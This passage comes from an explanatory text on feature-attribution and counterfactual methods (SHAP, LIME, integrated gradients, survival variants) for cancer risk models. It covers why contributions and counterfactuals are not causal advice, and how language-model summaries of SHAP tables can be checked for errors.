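Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The value v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S count as known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the invented patient, measured from the healthy 60-year-old, the formula gives 3.5 points to smoking, 2.2 to platelets, 1.8 to age and 1.3 to COPD. Smoking's contribution is lower than the earlier 5.1 because the formula assigns part of the combined effect to age and COPD.

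Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties at once, among all methods that explain a score by adding up contributions:

- Local accuracy: the reference score plus the contributions equals the patient's score.
- Missingness: an input that the method marks as absent gets zero. This is a bookkeeping rule, and it doesn't prevent credit for a blood test the patient never had.
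- Consistency: if a developer alters the model so that an input's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its contribution can't fall.

Game theorists usually derive the same formula from a different list of axioms. Under these axioms, two inputs with identical effects get equal contributions, and an input that never affects v(S) gets zero. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models. In the nicotine-patch example, these axioms would give the code and the prescription 0.8 each, whereas removing one at a time gave each of them zero.

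The axioms guarantee that the SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline score. They don't specify how to define v(S), the score of a record when only the entries in S are known, and most disputes about SHAP come from that choice. A SHAP value is also not a prediction of how much the score would change if the entry changed. Smoking's SHAP value is 3.5 points, but deleting the smoking entry lowers the score by 7.1 points.

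The number of records to score doubles with each added input. Thirty inputs require more than a billion records, and Park and colleagues' cancer models have about 27,000 inputs. Programs therefore try a random sample of orders of the inputs or use a shortcut that suits one type of model.

### Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around one patient. The program makes many altered copies of the record with some inputs switched off, scores each copy with the opaque model, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the patient. It then fits the linear model to these scores and reports its weights as the contributions. In Lundberg and Lee's notation, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

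L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, L is the squared mismatch between the two, π is the weight on each copy, and Ω is a penalty for complexity that can limit g to a handful of inputs.

This is the kind of imitation that Rudin objects to, except that the copy only has to match the original model on records close to one patient's. The developer decides how close, and that choice affects the explanation. If the linear model is fitted only to the invented patient's own record and the four records with a single item removed, it can match all five scores perfectly. Its weight for smoking is then 7.1 points, the same as the change from removing smoking alone, but it would give the healthy 60-year-old a risk of −11%. If it is fitted to all 16 possible records, weighted equally, smoking's weight falls to 3.2 points, and the linear model gives the patient a risk of 6.3% instead of 9.1%.

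Lundberg and Lee found the weighting of records that makes the linear model's coefficients equal the Shapley values. They call this version Kernel SHAP, and it works for any model. With four inputs, a record with one or three of them switched on gets a weight of 0.25, and a record with two gets 0.125. The patient and the reference get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match both of their scores exactly. LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb, so its contributions may not add up to the score or may break the consistency rule. LIME can still be useful for a very short explanation, provided the program also reports how far the linear model's score is from the real one.

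### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Software for neural networks can compute the gradients for all inputs at once, which takes little computation. But a gradient at the patient's own record can be misleading, because the output of some networks levels off as an input increases. If smoking more would no longer raise a very heavy smoker's predicted risk, the gradient for smoking is near zero, even if smoking accounts for most of the score.

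Integrated gradients avoid this by covering the whole distance from a reference record, which researchers here call the baseline, to the patient. The program moves all the inputs together in a straight line from one to the other, computes the gradients at many points on the way, averages them, and multiplies each average by how far that input moved. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, write the contribution of input i as

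IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model, x is the patient's record, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores.

For the invented model, integrated gradients divide the 8.9-point difference between 0.25% and 9.1% among the inputs in proportion to the log-odds each adds, so smoking gets 1.6/3.7 of it, or 3.8 points. The midpoint of the line is a 65-year-old whose smoking and COPD inputs are both 0.5. The invented formula works for these values, but a neural network trained on zeros and ones may return almost any risk for them.

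The methods give these contributions, in percentage points, for the invented patient:

| Input | Single removal | LIME (all records count equally) | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 7.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Raised platelets | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Age | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| COPD | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Sum before rounding | 20.1 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The methods agree on the order here because the model is so simple, but on real models they often disagree. There is no true value that would settle whether smoking contributed 3.5 or 3.8 points. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the whole family of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every method depends on assumptions, which they want researchers to report along with the contributions. Some answers are still worse than others. The first column is wrong as a way of dividing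 up the risk, because its contributions add up to more than twice that risk.

### Matching the method to the model

Gradient methods work poorly on decision trees. A tree might send everyone with a platelet count above 400 down one branch and everyone else down another, so the output jumps at 400 and is flat on either side. Developers instead use TreeSHAP, which computes SHAP values from the branches of each tree without scoring every combination of inputs. It then adds up the results for all the trees, as the axiom about sums of models allows. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* (Yang and Liu, 2026) reports that tree models with SHAP dominate recent work with health records. TreeSHAP is the obvious choice for Park and colleagues' XGBoost models.

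*Understanding Feature Importance of Prediction Models* (Rai, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used SHAP on two tree-based models and a neural network that identify lung cancer from British primary care records. Age and smoking status contributed most overall, but the contributions of inputs to an individual patient's prediction varied with the model. So if a hospital replaces its model, patients may get different explanations for their predicted risk even though their records have not changed.

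Many researchers don't explain their models. Alharbi and Alfayez (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction*, found 21 machine-learning studies on predicting pancreatic cancer. Three of them used an explanation method, mainly SHAP or a version of it for survival models.

Integrated gradients suits neural networks, including those that read long sequences of codes. Zheng and colleagues' network reads a US veteran's diagnoses and prescriptions in order, with their dates, and estimates the risk of pancreatic cancer over periods of up to five years. A code is either in the record or not, so the method's straight line has to run through the lists of numbers the network uses to represent codes. *PANCDetect* also applies integrated gradients to a network that predicts pancreatic cancer from coded records.

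To see which codes mattered across many patients, Zheng and colleagues counted how often each code was among the top 10% of contributions in a patient's history, and adjusted for how common the code was. Among diagnoses, high blood pressure ranked first, diabetes second and acute pancreatitis fourth. Metformin ranked fifth among drugs, although other research has linked it to a lower risk of pancreatic cancer. It probably ranked high because it indicates that the patient has diabetes. The researchers warn that integrated gradients measure each code's influence in the context of the rest of the record, not its separate effect.

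SHAP can also handle sequences if the program hides entries instead of setting them to a reference value. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, did this for Delphi-2M, the model that forecasts more than a thousand diseases. The program hid one or several past events at a time and recorded how the output changed. For one person, shortly before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer at 68, a series of digestive diseases had raised the predicted rate of that cancer 19-fold. Delphi-2M outputs the logarithms of rates, so the contributions of those diseases add up to about 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19.

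Some of the contributions computed for Delphi-2M reflect how UK Biobank gathered its data. The study had hospital records for only some participants and periods. Hospitals diagnose 93% of blood poisoning cases, and the model predicts blood poisoning at eight times the rate in people who have any other hospital entry as in people who have none. Part of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But an entry can also raise the score just by showing that the person's hospital data are in the file. SHAP would correctly attribute that increase to the entry, even though there is no medical reason for a doctor to find.

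Hiding a single event can also leave a strange history, such as years of insulin prescriptions with no diabetes diagnosis. Yang and Liu add that applying SHAP to a snapshot of the record may miss the order of events, and they suggest computing contributions visit by visit.

### Contributions that change over time

Many cancer models return a whole curve, with the chance of remaining free of the diagnosis for one year, two years and so on. Krzyziński, Baniecki and colleagues (2022), in *SurvSHAP(t)*, repeat the SHAP calculation at every time point, so that each input has its own curve of contributions. At any time t,

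patient's S(t) = average S(t) + sum of the contributions at t

where S(t) is the chance that the event hasn't happened by then. An input that raises cancer risk therefore has a negative contribution. (The similarly named SurvSHAP, without the t, is a different method that explains groups of patients with similar predicted survival, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) points out.)

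Krzyziński and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated people, with one input whose effect reverses over time. In a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, that input's contribution changed sign over time for 95% of people. In a Cox model, which can't represent such a reversal, it changed sign for no one. But in the forest, the contribution of an input that was almost pure noise also changed sign for 48% of people. A change of sign is therefore weak evidence that a risk factor's effect really reverses, particularly if the contribution is small.

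They also compared SurvSHAP(t) with SurvLIME, a version of LIME that fits a Cox model around the patient and gives each input one fixed weight. On two simulated datasets where the correct ranking of inputs was known, SurvSHAP(t)'s rankings correlated with it at 0.92 and 0.75, and SurvLIME's at 0.76 and 0.45. In a forest trained on 299 people with heart failure, one patient's ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, mattered more as time went on. A Cox model trained on the same data treated that patient's platelets differently than the forest did.

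The main drawback is computing time, because a slow calculation has to cover many time points. Langbein, Koenen and Wright (2025), in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, offer a faster version for neural networks, GradSHAP(t), which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. They tried it on a network that predicts survival with a brain tumour. For a 43-year-old man, a favourable mutation kept predicted survival above average in the early months. His predicted survival later fell below average, possibly because the tumour lacked another favourable genetic change and the mutation's effect had faded.

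The same researchers point out that a factor's contribution to survival usually changes over time, even if the factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at all times. In the hazard version of the invented model, smoking always multiplies the hazard by about 5. If the baseline hazard is constant, removing smoking lowers the patient's one-year risk by 1.6 points and the five-year risk by 7.6. The five-year reduction is larger because more diagnoses have had time to occur.

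### Log-odds or percentage points

On the log-odds scale, the invented patient's SHAP values relative to the healthy 60-year-old are the model's terms, which are 1.6, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Smoking accounts for 43% of the total, compared with 39% on the probability scale, so the choice of scale hardly affects the shares for this patient.

But the scale can change whether a patient counts as above or below average. In an invented reference group, half the people have the patient's risk of 9.1% and half have a risk of 0.25%. Their average risk is 4.7%, but their average log-odds is −4.15, which corresponds to a risk of only 1.6%. For someone with a 3% risk, the contributions add up to a positive number in log-odds, so a chart of them would show what made the risk high. In percentage points they add up to a negative number, and the chart would show what made the risk low.

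Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove that something similar happens in survival models. A plain Cox model adds up its inputs on the log-hazard scale, with no interactions, but interactions appear when the result is converted to a hazard or a survival probability. The two-input example also contains an interaction. Starting from 0.8%, smoking alone adds 3.1 points and platelets alone add 1.2, but together they add 8.3, so 4.0 points come from the combination. SHAP splits these equally, 2.0 to each input. Langbein and colleagues' method can report the shared part separately, which is more informative but gives the reader an extra number for every pair of inputs.

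XGBoost adds its trees' outputs on the log-odds scale, so TreeSHAP normally reports contributions in log-odds. A developer checking the model will want those numbers. A patient will find percentage points easier to understand, and an action threshold is also a percentage. Whichever scale is used, the explanation has to name it. Otherwise a reader could take "smoking: +1.6" to mean 1.6 percentage points, when removing smoking would lower the risk by 7.1 percentage points.

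### Compared with whom

Instead of the healthy 60-year-old, the reference could be a 70-year-old smoker with normal platelets and no COPD, whose risk is 2.4%. The invented patient's age and smoking then contribute nothing, because the two people don't differ in either. Platelets contribute the most, at 4.3 points, and COPD contributes 2.4 points.

Both explanations are faithful to the model. One explains why the patient's risk is higher than a healthy 60-year-old's, and the other why it is higher than that of most smokers of the same age. The patient's doctor may well find the second more useful, since the doctor already knows about the smoking, and raised platelets could be a sign of an existing tumour.

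Most software compares the patient with a whole population. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the SHAP value is then

φᵢ = weight × (patient's value − average value)

if the program treats the inputs as independent. Suppose 20% of an invented general population smokes and 10% has raised platelets. Smoking contributes 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 to the patient's log-odds, and platelets contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the reference is a lung clinic where 60% smoke and 20% have raised platelets, smoking contributes 0.64 and platelets 0.72. The patient, the model and the score are all the same, but the leading reason has changed. A non-smoker also gets a contribution under this rule, −0.32 in the general population, because not smoking makes them safer than average.

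Integrated gradients need a baseline record, and developers often use one made up of zeros or averages. In their 2025 paper on neural networks, Langbein and colleagues warn that zero can have a clinical meaning, since a laboratory value of zero might indicate a disease. Averages can produce a record that no real patient could have, such as one that is 20% a smoker. GradSHAP(t) avoids these problems by drawing its baselines at random from real patients. This is safer, but the explanation still has to specify which patients they were. For example, "Smoking raised your risk by 3.5 points" is incomplete without a comparison such as "compared with a healthy 60-year-old".

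### True to the model or true to the data

When a SHAP program treats an input as unknown, it has to fill the gap with something. The interventional version fills it with values from reference patients picked at random. The conditional version picks only patients who match what it already knows about this one. In symbols, with x for the patient and X for a random person from the reference population:

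interventional: v(S) = average of f(x's values for S, X's values for the rest)

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) among people whose values for S match x's

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which is rarely true of health records.

Suppose the invented patient's record also lists a cough, and that in the reference population where 20% smoke, every smoker has a cough on record and nobody else does. The model has no weight for cough, so changing that entry never moves the score. The interventional version therefore gives cough zero and smoking the full 1.28. In the conditional version, we can infer from the cough that the patient smokes, and from the smoking that the patient has a cough, so whichever of the two comes first gets the full 1.28 and the other gets zero. Averaged over the orders, each gets 0.64.

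Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with the inputs the model used, while the interventional version gave it none. Langbein and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for survival models.

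Critics of the conditional version find it absurd to credit an input that the model never reads. Its defenders reply that an input can influence a score indirectly. If a developer removes ethnicity from a model but leaves in the postcode, the conditional version may show that ethnicity still matters through the postcode. Chen and colleagues accept this use, though they note that an ordinary correlation check could also reveal the link. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional version requires a second model of how all the inputs relate to one another, which could easily be wrong for a record with thousands of codes.

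The interventional version has the opposite problem, because it scores records that no real person could have. In the cough example, these are smokers without a cough and non-smokers with one. This is harmless for a linear formula. But the training data for a neural network or a set of trees includes no such people, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless, and SHAP still averages those scores into the contributions.

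Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the question. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan, then set each applicant's inputs to the average one by one, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was nearly inevitable, because for a linear model the interventional ranking orders inputs by how much setting them to the average would change the score. But the experiment does show that an applicant who follows the conditional ranking can end up changing things the model doesn't use.

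Their other test used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and ranked the genes by their SHAP values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it gave some credit to genes that the model had not used but that were correlated with ones it had. A biologist looking for genes to test wants to know about those candidates, and cares little about which genes this particular model used.

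*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a compromise that splits each value into a part due to the model and a part due to the links between inputs. In the cough example, this split would show that cough's 0.64 comes entirely from its link with smoking.

A patient who asks why the score is 9.1% is asking about the calculation, so the interventional version is the better basis for the answer. A letter saying that half of smoking's contribution came from the cough would be false, and the patient could find this out by asking the clinic to delete the cough and run the model again. The conditional version is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which entries in a record are associated with later cancer, though neither version shows what causes the cancer.

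The impossible records remain a problem even when the interventional version is the right choice. Yang and Liu recommend grouping strongly correlated inputs so the program switches them on and off together. For the invented patient, smoking, cough and COPD could form one group, which would contribute 2.1 of the 3.7 log-odds that separate the patient from the healthy 60-year-old. The program would then score fewer impossible records, and nobody would have to split the credit between smoking and cough. But the patient could no longer tell from the explanation that the model never used the cough.

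## Working out what would change the score, and why that is not advice

A counterfactual is a changed version of the patient's record for which the model would give a different score or decision. The invented patient has a five-year lung cancer risk of 9.1%, and the invented clinic offers a scan to anyone above 5%. The patient would fall below that threshold with normal platelets (3.9%) or with "non-smoker" in place of "smoker" (2.0%).

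Both statements are true of the model. But a patient who hears "your risk would be 2.0% if you didn't smoke" may well take it as a promise that quitting would lower their risk to 2.0%, which the calculation doesn't support.

### Searching for the nearest record

With four inputs, a program can simply try every possible change. With thousands of inputs it has to search. Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, describe a common approach, which Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The program looks for the record x′ that minimises

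λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the score wanted, x is the patient's real record, and d is the distance between the two records. The first term penalises missing the target, the second penalises changing too much, and λ sets the balance between them.

The developer has to choose the distance measure. Suppose that for the invented patient each yes-or-no change adds 1 to the distance, and so does every ten years of age. To reach 5%, the log-odds must fall by 0.64, from −2.3 to −2.94. Removing COPD isn't enough, because its weight is only 0.5. Removing either smoking or the raised platelets is enough, at a distance of 1. Making the patient 9.2 years younger is also enough, at a distance of only 0.92, so the nearest record that reaches 5% has an age of 60.8.

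Developers therefore add constraints. They can prevent age from decreasing, fix inputs such as sex and past diagnoses, and limit blood tests to a plausible range. For the invented patient, this leaves a change in smoking or a change in platelets, tied at a distance of 1. The program DiCE could show both, because it returns several counterfactuals at once and favours ones that differ from each other.

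The tie would break if the model stored the platelet count itself. Doctors usually call a count raised when it is above 450 billion per litre. If the invented patient's count were 455 and the model added its 0.9 only above 450, a drop of 5 would lower the score from 9.1% to 3.9%. Two blood samples from the same person can easily differ by more than 5. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* that the smallest change that flips a prediction is a poor basis for clinical recommendations. Measurements always vary a little, and real treatment takes time and has to be kept up.

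Sin and Toutounchian's own method takes pairs of people whom the model classifies differently and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds where the decision changes. It discards the points that break the constraints and returns the nearest remaining point. Sin and Toutounchian hope to pass the result to a language model, which would suggest treatments to move the patient towards "no disease". But the constraints only ensure that the new record is possible. They don't show whether a treatment that produced those values would prevent the disease.

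Bezerra, Viana and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI*, inadvertently give an example of why a change that would lower a score is not advice. They ran a points score for ten-year cardiovascular risk on all 22,000 possible combinations of inputs and worked out which inputs would have to change to put each patient in a lower risk category. In 47% of cases, changing one input was enough. They present the results as targets for intervention, and treatment for high blood pressure appears in 31% of them.

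In the points table for men, a patient treated for high blood pressure gets two more points than an untreated patient with the same blood pressure, so the only way to lower the score through the treatment entry is to stop treatment. A treated man with 15 points has a risk of 21.6%, which counts as high. Without the treatment entry, he has 13 points and a risk of 15.6%, which counts as moderate. But if he stopped taking his pills, his blood pressure would probably go up. The two extra points presumably reflect the years of high blood pressure that led to the prescription.

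### What quitting does to the risk

If the invented patient stops smoking today, the clinic can update the entry tomorrow and the score will fall to 2.0%, even though the patient's lungs will have barely changed. The model's only smoking input is whether the patient currently smokes, so it gives someone who has just quit the same score as if they had never smoked. With the new score, the patient would also no longer qualify for the scan.

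Frick, Hallsson and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Adapted Lung Cancer Screening Starting Ages for Former Smokers*, followed 86,035 UK Biobank participants who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 20 years. People who had quit within the past five years had 0.80 times the lung cancer hazard of those who still smoked. The ratio was 0.60 after 6 to 10 years, 0.42 after 11 to 15, and 0.25 after more than 15. Applying 0.80 to the invented patient gives a five-year risk of roughly 7.4%. The ratio's 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.00 corresponds to risks of 5.9% to 9.1%, so the patient should still get the scan.

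Other cohorts also show that quitters keep much of their risk. Park, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Cancer Risk Following Smoking Cessation in Korea*, found that men who quit for good had 0.58 times the lung cancer hazard of men who kept smoking, while men who had never smoked had 0.16 times. The quitters' risk rose slightly for the first five years, perhaps because some men quit when they already felt ill. It took 12 years to fall to half that of men who kept smoking. In a German cohort, *Smoking history, eligibility for lung cancer screening and risk of death* found no significant fall in risk after quitting when it compared quitters with people who had never smoked.

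The studies disagree about how much of the extra risk fades, partly because they use different comparison groups. The risk for people who keep smoking continues to grow. In Frick and colleagues' model, each year of age multiplies the hazard by 1.09, so the hazard doubles in about eight years. That more than offsets the factor of 0.60 for someone who quit eight years ago. Quitting seems to work largely by preventing a steep rise in risk, which is a very good reason to quit, but it won't bring the invented patient's risk down to 2.0% within five years.

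### How an input can predict cancer without causing it

Raised platelets are probably an early sign of cancer more often than a cause. Some tumours release interleukin 6, a signalling protein that leads the liver to make more of the hormone that controls platelet production. *Incidence of Cancer Among Adults With Thrombocytosis in Ontario, Canada* (Giannakeas and Narod, 2021) compared about 52,000 adults with newly raised platelets with similar people whose counts were normal. The group with raised platelets had 2.67 times the risk of a solid tumour in the first two years, but only 1.10 times the risk in years three to five. If raised platelets caused the tumours, the higher risk should have lasted longer.

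Platelets may, however, play some causal part in one type of lung cancer, squamous cell. *Analysis of Platelet Count and New Cancer Diagnosis Over a 10-Year Period* (Giannakeas, Kotsopoulos and colleagues, 2022) found that high counts were most strongly linked to lung cancer in the six months before diagnosis, but a weaker link was already present ten years before. The study didn't match patients on smoking, which could explain some of the link. *High Circulating Platelet Count as a Risk Factor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used inherited variants that affect platelet counts, since a tumour can't change the genes a person was born with. Genetically higher counts were linked to a higher risk of squamous cell lung cancer, with an odds ratio of 1.62 per standard deviation.

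An input can also predict a disease without causing it because of a confounder, which is something that affects both. Nicotine patches would predict lung cancer in a model with poor data on smoking, because smokers use them. A patient who refused the patches would get a lower score but lose some help with quitting. Treatment can also make a dangerous condition look protective. Asthma looked protective in pneumonia patients because those who had it went straight to intensive care.

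Some inputs are useful only because they correct the reading of another input. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their example,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise

With a glucose reading of 130, diabetes is almost certain (99%) if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate at breakfast, but very unlikely (under 0.1%) if the patient ate 100, because the breakfast then accounts for the high reading. A model given both the glucose reading and the carbohydrate intake will correctly lower the predicted risk after a big breakfast, and SHAP values based on those predictions will show carbohydrate as protective, even though eating more would do nothing to prevent diabetes.

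Records also reflect whom doctors chose to test. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. About half had a mammogram in the next ten years, and the researchers treated the cancer status of the others as unknown. The UK invites all women for screening from the age of 50, so women who have a mammogram earlier tend to be at higher risk than women of the same age who don't. Women already over 40 could turn 50 during the study and get a routine invitation, whatever their risk. As a result, the model predicted that breast cancer risk first rises with age and then falls, which contradicts decades of evidence. When the researchers fixed the group's average risk at the known figure of about 2%, the false decline disappeared. A woman of 44 could have read in a faithful explanation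 of the uncorrected model that her age lowered her risk.

### Studies that call important inputs risk factors

Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat contributions as causes. Other papers are more careful but still present important inputs as grounds for prevention. Jiang (2025), in *Association Between Risk Factors and Major Cancers*, trained three kinds of model on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and ranked the inputs for four cancers. The stated goals include personalised prevention. The samples were small, with 199 lung cancer patients and 29 breast cancer patients. Each group was matched with an equal number of people without cancer who had similar demographics, which removed nearly all the difference in age. The random forest still ranked age first for all four cancers, and it ranked religion third and marital status fourth for breast cancer. Age does raise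 the risk of cancer, but after this matching the ranking can't be evidence for it. Random forests also tend to give high importance to inputs with many possible values, such as age.

The hospital had more data on the patients with cancer than on their controls. Patients with lung cancer had 26 diagnosis codes on average and their controls had 15, with similar gaps for the other cancers. Almost any common illness would therefore look like a risk factor, and the paper reports raised odds of cancer for people with heart disease, diabetes, depression and anaemia. Jiang acknowledges that anaemia may result from the cancer and that the study can't establish causes. The study can suggest associations to test elsewhere, but it gives no reason to expect that treating depression or high cholesterol would prevent cancer.

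*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a paper on predicting live births after fertility treatment, warns that a large SHAP value for an input doesn't mean that changing that input would change the outcome.

### Do readers take a counterfactual as advice?

Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with salaries in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They asked 93 adults to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. One group considered nine factors, from a master's degree to an office plant, without hearing about any AI. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000. A third group received the same information as the second, plus a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an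 office plant. Everyone rated how strongly each factor is associated with a higher salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it.

People who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend acting, but they didn't rate the factors as better predictors than the second group did, so the counterfactuals had apparently changed their beliefs about causes. The effect was small, and it wasn't significant for education and job sector, which people already believed to affect pay. A second experiment with 271 people found the same pattern. It also tested a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations don't show what causes a higher salary. With the note, people were no more willing to recommend acting than those who had seen only the prediction.

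This is indirect evidence about cancer scores, since the participants were lay people judging a familiar subject. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for unfamiliar subjects. That seems right, because most people know that getting an office plant won't raise their salary, but few know whether lowering their platelet count would protect them from cancer. *Features of Explainability* (2022) found that people trusted counterfactuals more than causal explanations and were more satisfied with them, and warns that explanations can increase trust and satisfaction without giving people any insight into the system.

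Clinicians want advice from these tools too. In *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023), doctors who saw predictions of kidney disease with explanations asked which factors they could change and whether any of the patient's drugs were harming the kidneys. Those questions are about causes, and they can't be answered from how much each factor contributed to a risk model's prediction.

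Some designers respond by showing only the inputs that a patient can change. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) describes a tool that does this because its designers expected clinicians to be confused if they could alter fixed inputs. For the invented patient, such a tool would hide age and COPD, which account for 1.2 of the 3.7 log-odds by which the patient's score exceeds that of the healthy 60-year-old. It would still show both smoking and platelets as things to change. A doctor can change both, but there is good evidence only for smoking that changing it prevents cancer.

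### What a causal claim would need

A claim about the effect of quitting has to specify an action, an alternative and a period, such as stopping today and not restarting, compared with smoking for another five years. Researchers write the risk under an action as P(cancer | do(quit)). The model instead estimates P(cancer | recorded as a non-smoker), the risk among people whose records already have that entry. These risks are equal only under strong assumptions.

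A trial that assigns people to an action at random is the most direct way to estimate its effect. Without one, researchers need a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to decide which differences between people to adjust for. Martin and Haufe build such a graph into a new version of SHAP, which correctly gives the diabetic patient's breakfast no importance. If the graph is wrong, the result may be wrong too. The studies of quitters come closer to a causal answer than a risk model does, because they compare people who quit with people who kept smoking and adjust for how much both had smoked. However, these studies can't fully account for people who quit because of early symptoms.

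The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses three steps to work out what would happen to a particular patient. Sin and Toutounchian summarise them but set them aside as too difficult for data with many inputs. For the invented patient's platelets, the first step uses the record to infer what it doesn't show, including the chance that a tumour is already there. The second sets the platelet count to normal without changing its causes, and the third recalculates the risk. If the tumour raised the platelets and not the other way round, the risk doesn't change. The ordinary counterfactual skips the first step, so its 3.9% is the score of a different patient whose platelets were never raised.

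### When a counterfactual is useful

That 3.9% is the right score if the raised platelet count was a laboratory error. A doctor can therefore use a counterfactual to see which entries to check before acting on a score. For the invented patient, an error in either the platelet count or the smoking entry would change the decision about the scan, but an error in the COPD code would not. The doctor can repeat the blood test and ask whether the patient still smokes. But if the patient quit last year, the doctor shouldn't rely on the model's 2.0%.

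If the platelet count is still high, a doctor can use it to help choose the next test. Giannakeas and Narod suggest a chest X-ray and a CT scan to look for lung cancer in people with newly raised platelets. In their cohort, 2.0% of men with raised platelets were diagnosed with lung cancer within two years, compared with 0.4% of men with normal counts.

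## Turning the contributions into a written explanation

A busy doctor may not want to study a table of contributions, so many recent systems use a language model to turn the table into a paragraph. The risk model still calculates the score, and SHAP or a similar method still divides it into contributions. The language model only has to put these into words, but it can reverse the direction of a contribution, get the order of importance wrong, or cite a test the patient never had.

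### From a table to a paragraph

In an early medical example, *Redefining Digital Health Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2023) connected GPT-4 to a cardiovascular risk model and to SHAP, so that a doctor could ask in ordinary language for a patient's ten-year risk and the reasons for it. For one patient with a risk of 4.2%, GPT-4 replied that the risk came mainly from age and family history, and that being a woman, not smoking and having little lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, had lowered it. The doctor could also see which program GPT-4 had used for each answer, which confirms that it ran SHAP but not that it described the result correctly.

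Many later systems fill in a fixed prompt instead of holding a conversation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, which concerns abnormal heart rhythms, the prompt lists the name, measured value, SHAP value and direction of each leading input. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* adds average values for the patient group and the cut-offs between low and high risk, so that the prompt shows whether a value is unusual. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* forbids new diagnoses, treatment advice and causal claims, which is sensible because a table of contributions supports none of these.

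For the invented patient, compared with the healthy 60-year-old, the table would be:

| Item | Patient's value | Contribution (log-odds) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Current smoker | +1.6 | 1 |
| Platelets | Raised | +0.9 | 2 |
| Age | 70 | +0.7 | 3 |
| COPD | On record | +0.5 | 4 |

Suppose the language model writes: "This patient's five-year risk of lung cancer is 9.1%, mainly due to COPD. Current smoking and an age of 70 also add to it, and the raised platelet count adds a little." COPD actually contributes least, at 0.5 of the 3.7 log-odds, but few doctors would object to the explanation because the patient has COPD and it often occurs with lung cancer. A doctor who believed it might see no need to repeat the blood test, even though the decision about the scan depends on the platelet count and not on COPD.

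### Checking value, direction and rank

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduced automatic checks that can catch this kind of error. A language model extracts the paragraph's claims about each item: the patient's value, whether the item raised or lowered the score, and how important it was compared with the others. An ordinary program then compares these claims with the table. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) applies the same checks, under the names value, sign and rank agreement, to explanations written for different audiences.

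The invented paragraph has every value right, and all four items raise the score. But it ranks them as COPD, smoking, age, platelets, and only age is in the correct place, so the rank accuracy is 25%. The average of the three checks would be 75%, even though the paragraph's main message is wrong.

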